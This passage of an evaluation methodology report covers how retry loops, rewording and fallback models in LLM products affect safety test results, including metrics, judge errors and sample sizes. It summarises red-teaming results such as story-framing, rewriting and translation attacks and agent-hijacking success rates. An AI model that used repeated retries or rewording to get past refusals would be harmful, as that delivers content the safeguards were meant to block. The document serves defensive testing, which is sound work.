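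The equivalent test for refusals would compare two copies of one scaffold with the same model, prompts, tools, attempt budget and judge. Both copies would retry after dropped connections and malformed answers, but only one would retry after a refusal. The difference in harmful answers returned would measure the safety effect of retrying refusals, and the difference in harmless requests answered would measure the benefit. Running the bare model with and without retries after refusals would show how much the rest of the scaffold adds to the safety effect.

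For a resampling loop, the researchers could save money by recording five complete attempts at each request, each from a fresh start, and working out what each rule would have returned. Both rules would then use the same answers, so chance differences between runs could not affect the comparison. This doesn't work for self-correction, because each new prompt depends on the last answer.

A self-correction test would also have to control what the model sees after a refusal. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that leaving a failed tool call and its error message in the prompt made small models more likely to write the same call again. Deleting the failed attempt and starting over worked even worse, because it restored the prompt that had led to the failure. If refusals behave the same way, both kinds of retry would often produce another refusal, and a loop that replaced the refusal with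 new instructions would be riskier than either.

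## How to test a model together with its retry loop

A developer can run the missing test on their own product. It takes a set of harmful requests, a set of harmless ones that the model might mistakenly refuse, the finished program, and a judge.

The first test takes the least work and involves no harmful content. The developer replaces the model with a script that refuses every request, as Joshi did with Crewroom, and counts the calls. The script should return each form a refusal can take: plain prose, a separate refusal field, a classifier's stop reason, and valid JSON that contains only an apology. If the program stops after one call each time, it doesn't retry refusals, and ordinary single-attempt tests are enough. If the summary program makes 15 calls when its own code allows five, another layer of software is retrying too.

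### Choosing what to measure

Suppose the developer sends each of five harmful requests to the model three times, then works out what a retry loop would have returned if it had stopped at the first response that wasn't a refusal.

| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Loop delivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | refusal | refusal | harmful | harmful |
| B | harmless | harmful | refusal | harmless |
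| C | refusal | refusal | refusal | refusal |
| D | harmful | harmful | harmless | harmful |
| E | refusal | harmless | refusal | harmless |

Four of the 15 attempts produced a harmful answer, a single-attempt rate of 27%. Three of the five requests got at least one harmful answer, so ASR@3 is 60%. The loop delivered a harmful answer for two requests (40%). The model refused one request (20%) on all three attempts.

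For the summary program, the delivered answer matters most, because the program discards the others. With request B, the loop would have stopped at the harmless answer and never made the harmful second attempt. ASR@N is the better measure when users can resubmit a request as often as they like. It also suits agents, because failing the accept test doesn't undo a harmful action such as sending an email.

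The single-attempt rate can be compared with published figures. The share refused on every attempt is most useful for harmless requests, where it shows how many users still get nothing after every retry.

The developer should choose among these before seeing any results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, makes the same point about test scores in general. It notes that the rule for combining several attempts changes what a test measures, and it suggests worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

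### Fixing the number of attempts

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends setting attempt budgets before the test and reporting the results as a sequence. If the budget isn't set in advance, a tester can pick whichever number of attempts looks best afterwards.

The choice of response budget can reverse a ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on Vicuna-7B. One rewrote the request repeatedly and could draw up to 25 responses, while the other put the request in a science-fiction story and got one response. Rewriting scored 64% and the story 32%. When each could draw at most five responses, the story scored 66% and rewriting 16%. The second comparison also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the budget may not explain the whole reversal.

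For a program that makes up to five attempts, the developer could report results for one to five attempts, and for 20 to cover users who resubmit. With a resampling loop, one batch of 20 attempts per request gives the whole curve. If *c* of *n* attempts at a request were harmful, the chance that *k* of them picked at random include at least one harmful answer is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. One harmful answer in 20 gives 25% for five attempts, and two give 45%. The average over all requests is ASR@5, and it is less noisy than a figure based only on the first five attempts. A self-correction loop has to run from the start each time.

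A curve measured this way describes the whole setup rather than the model alone. Ulurmak and Kurban point out that the same model produces different curves under near-identical repeats, independently varied prompts, and attacks that adapt to its answers.

### Testing the program that customers will use

Anyone who tests only the bare model assumes that its answers to short test questions predict what it will do inside a scaffold. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) call this assumption scaffold-generalization in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. They argue that it is doubtful because an agent receives longer and messier inputs, can take more kinds of action, and interacts with its surroundings over time. They describe their case as preliminary, but the large scaffold effects on chemistry requests also cast doubt on the assumption.

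Testers should use the finished product's accept test, error messages, rewording rule, fallback list, attempt limits, system prompt and model settings. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B under slightly different conditions. The attack succeeded on 77% of requests in the standard setup, 71% when the model ran at lower numerical precision, and 47% without a system message.

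Some test setups disable part of the loop. According to UK AISI, Inspect's fallback option for Claude works only through Anthropic's own API. Inspect gives a warning and ignores the option on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services and in batch mode. A tester who used batch mode to save money would therefore be testing the chain without its fallback models.

Each trial also needs a new conversation, because Anthropic's sticky routing could otherwise keep the test on the second model after a fallback. Inspect records an empty list of handoffs for the affected turns, so they are easy to find afterwards.

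### Recording every attempt

For each attempt, the log should contain the full prompt, the response, the stop reason, the model that answered, the result of the accept test and the reason for any further attempt. The judge's labels should go in a separate log, with the judge's version and instructions. The International Network recommends keeping both kinds of log, because averages can hide problems such as subtle refusals.

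Testers can easily overlook which model gave an answer. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined examples a researcher had shared and found that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5. A fallback to another model can cause the same mix-up in a test, so testers who log only the requested model may attribute a harmful answer to the wrong one.

Inspect records both models, but it can't record why the first one declined, because Anthropic's API omits the category of the original refusal when a fallback answers. To learn which categories trigger the fallback, a developer has to run the test again with fallback switched off.

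### Switching off one part at a time

Six runs on the same requests show where a change in safety comes from:

| Run | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Bare model, one attempt | The baseline |
| Bare model, full attempt budget | What repetition adds without the scaffold |
| Finished program | What users receive |
| Finished program, stopping at refusals | What retrying refusals adds |
| Finished program, same prompt on every attempt | What rewording and error messages add |
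| Finished program, no fallback models | What the other models add |

Nguyen and colleagues recommend both bare-model runs. Without the second, a tester could mistake the effect of more attempts for an effect of the scaffold. A developer who can do only two runs should test the finished program and the version that stops at refusals.

If the program normally makes two attempts with each of two models, the run without fallback could make either two or four attempts with the first model. Keeping the total at four separates the effect of changing models from the effect of making fewer attempts.

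The separate effects won't add up to the total. Rewording a refused request has no effect in a program that stops at refusals, so the measured effect of retrying includes part of the effect of rewording.

### Measuring mistaken refusals

Every run should include harmless requests, because otherwise a program that refuses everything would look safest. Beyer and colleagues argue for always testing harmful and harmless requests together, and some developers already report results for both. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refused more harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both counts over GPT-5.6 Sol.

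To label a refusal as mistaken, testers need to know what the developer's policy allows. Beyer and colleagues contrast a plainly harmless question about how to stab a balloon with a request for help writing an email that resembles a phishing attempt, in order to learn the warning signs. A developer's policy might forbid the second. GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* explains that companies that sign the code commit to describing the topics their models are meant to refuse. Testers can check refusals against these descriptions.

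For the summary program, the harmless set should include documents the model has refused before, such as the chemical spill bulletin. These show how well the loop recovers from mistaken refusals, but they exaggerate how often such refusals happen. A random sample of ordinary documents gives that rate.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and that its errors are independent. For a request that never gets a harmful answer, the chance of at least one false alarm in N answers is

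1 − 0.99^N.

If a grader wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 4.9% after five answers and 63% after 100. A test with 100 attempts per request could therefore report a 63% attack success rate for a model that never wrote anything harmful.

The errors accumulate more slowly when most attempts are clear refusals, which a good judge rarely mislabels. If only five of the 100 responses are answers, the false success rate is about 4.9%. Errors also accumulate more slowly if they are correlated, for example because the judge labels similar answers the same way. Measuring delivered harm avoids most of the problem because the judge then labels at most one answer per request.

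A weak judge can distort the results far more than this. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, an attack that translated requests into less common languages had a 96% success rate according to a search for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a judge model. The authors reviewed 50 of Vicuna's final responses and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 of the judge's labels by hand. This is a sensible minimum for a test with one answer per request, but too few for a test with many answers per request. A judge that labels 100 harmless answers correctly could still have a 3% error rate, which would produce false successes on 14% of requests after five answers.

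It is usually more efficient to check the answers the judge flagged. In a test with 300 requests and five harmless answers to each, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of the answers produces about 15 false alarms, which a person can read in an afternoon. It also helps to check a random sample of the unflagged answers, since a judge can miss harm.

A judge designed to avoid false alarms may also help. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) replaces one open-ended judgment with several simpler tasks, though this will miss some real successes. The method has been tested only with small models.

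A developer can also correct for errors statistically. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a sample of answers that both people and the judge have labeled. The sample gives the judge's detection rate (the share of harmful answers it flags) and its false alarm rate (the share of harmless ones it flags). The corrected rate is

(flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

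If the judge flags 3% of answers, detects 90% of harmful ones and has a false alarm rate of 1%, the corrected rate of harmful answers is (0.03 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01), or about 2.2%. This correction works for single answers, including delivered ones. It works for ASR@N only if the tester measures the judge's errors on whole sets of N answers.

Fallback models make the correction harder. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that a tester can reuse this correction for another model only if the judge's error rates stay the same, while a rival method generally needs new human labels for every model. The error rates may well differ between models. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on 5.3 million responses and found that the gap between them varied by model, reaching 24% for one. So the hand-checked sample should include answers from every model in the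 chain.

The judge must also be separate from any safety filter in the loop. If the same classifier served as both, with the same threshold, every delivered answer would already have passed the judge, and the measured rate of harmful answers would be zero whatever the answers contained.

### How many requests are enough

Suppose a developer sends 300 different harmful requests to a model, once each, and gets no harmful answers. If the true rate of harmful answers were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^300, which is about 5% when p is 1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%.

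If the rate of harmful answers could be as high as 1% on each attempt, it could be as high as 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%, over five attempts. To bring the five-attempt limit down to 1%, the developer would need to find no harmful answers after either sending about 1,500 different requests once each or running 300 requests through the complete five-attempt loop. The second test takes at most the same 1,500 calls, needs only a fifth of the requests, and doesn't assume that attempts are independent or that the prompt stays the same.

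Repeating a few requests many times is a poor substitute for testing more requests. If a developer sent 60 requests five times each and every request always got the same outcome, the 300 trials would contain only 60 independent results. The upper limit on the single-attempt rate would be 4.9% instead of 1%. Generalized linear mixed models can account for this by treating differences between questions separately from chance variation between runs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends these models in its report AI 800-3 and found that they often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

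Comparisons between runs also need large samples. If the version that stops at refusals delivers harmful output on 1% of requests and the full loop does so on 5%, you would need a separate sample of about 280 requests for each to detect the difference 80% of the time. Using the same requests in both runs usually reduces the number needed.

Extrapolation helps a developer estimate what a persistent user could get from 1,000 attempts, which SABER predicted well from 100. But it fails if the loop rewords requests, changes models or triggers a safeguard that reacts to repetition. The test must also produce some harmful answers, because without them the developer can learn little about how the chance of harm varies between requests.

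Extrapolation magnifies judge errors. If every attempt gets an answer and the judge has a 1% false alarm rate, a curve extrapolated to 1,000 attempts will approach 100% even for a perfectly safe model. Reports should therefore show measured and predicted points separately.

### How the test software changes the score

The software that runs a test may have its own retry rules. Suppose a model solves 80% of the tasks in a biology test when it answers, but refuses 30% of the time. If the software scores a refusal as zero, as Inspect typically does, the result is 56%. If the software retries each refusal up to three times and refusals are independent across attempts, the result is 79%. If the model always refuses the same tasks, the result stays at 56% even with retries. If the tester leaves refused tasks out of the average, the result is 80%.

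Each of these scores is valid for a different purpose. A tester who wants to know whether a model could help build a weapon needs to measure its ability without refusals, because the 56% score would understate the danger. The International Network's guide allows testers measuring the upper limit of a model's ability to revise prompts to reduce refusals, if they document every change and say whether safeguards were on. A tester who wants to know what users will receive should leave the refusals in. Reporting the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately serves both purposes.

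In a safety test, the testing software's retries multiply the product's own, and the software's retry settings can also multiply each other. In Inspect, `retry_on_error` reruns a task after any error, including the one that `fail_on_refusal` raises. With two reruns and the three retries that `deepagent` allows by default, a model could refuse the same step 12 times (three runs of four attempts each) before the task failed.

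Judges can refuse too, because they have to read harmful material. In Inspect, a tester can exempt the judge from `fail_on_refusal`. The tester should then count unlabeled answers separately, since treating them as harmless could hide the worst ones.

### Official guidance and system cards

Official guidance supports much of this protocol, but it is voluntary and some of it does not cover refusals. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes its 25-attempt tests, says that testing several attempts may give a more realistic estimate of risk when an attacker can retry. It also recommends reporting each harmful task separately, because an average gives a harmless email the same weight as the theft of a user's files.

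A year later, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, for public comment. The draft covers both models and agent systems and is intended partly for companies that deploy AI. In August 2026, NIST released another draft, on building customized tests of AI systems. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as an alternative to one-size-fits-all tests. A developer with an unusual retry loop needs this kind of customized test.

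The International Network's guide, published in July 2026, does not cover refusal tests, agent tests or measurements of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, but its general advice still applies, particularly that a test should resemble real use as closely as practical.

The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models has a chapter on those that pose systemic risks, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces as *Safety & Security Chapter*. According to the International Network, an appendix to that chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have external validity, meaning that the results carry over to real conditions. A single-attempt test would be hard to defend as externally valid if the product makes five attempts.

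System cards now report results over repeated attempts more often for hijacking than for refusals. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 breaks down hijacking results by product type, number of attempts and safeguards. In the graphical interface, safeguards lowered the hijacking success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. For malicious coding requests, Anthropic's September card gave only an average over ten runs.

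OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, which approximates OpenAI's own use of the model, and repeat tests of jailbreaks found earlier. But published results don't always describe the version that customers get. OpenAI states that some of Astra's cybersecurity results reflect a special access program and "not the default production configuration". A customer with its own scaffold can't infer its risk directly from either kind of result.

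### Cost, endless configurations and divided responsibility

The most common objection is cost. With 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, the six runs need at most 15,600 calls for a budget of five. At two cents per call, that is about $310, though long documents and paying people to check the labels would add to it. The high cost of safety research comes largely from searching for attacks. Beyer and colleagues calculate that one common method takes 256,000 passes through the model for a single prompt. Testing an ordinary retry loop doesn't require that search, and even a few dozen requests are enough to detect a very large effect.

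Models, prompts and fallback lists keep changing, which creates many possible configurations, but a developer only has to test the ones they release. They can repeat the full test after changing the model, accept test, rewording rule, fallback list or attempt budget, and run a smaller fixed test set after minor updates. The script that always refuses takes almost no resources to run, so it can run after every code change.

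The hardest objection is about who should do the testing. A model's provider can't see every customer's loop, and a small company may lack a good set of harmful requests or anyone qualified to judge the answers. They can divide the work. The provider could send each harmful request 20 times and publish the number of harmful answers for each request, but not the requests themselves. A customer with a resampling loop could then estimate ASR@5 from those counts, and would need to test only how its own prompts, accept test and fallback models change the result.
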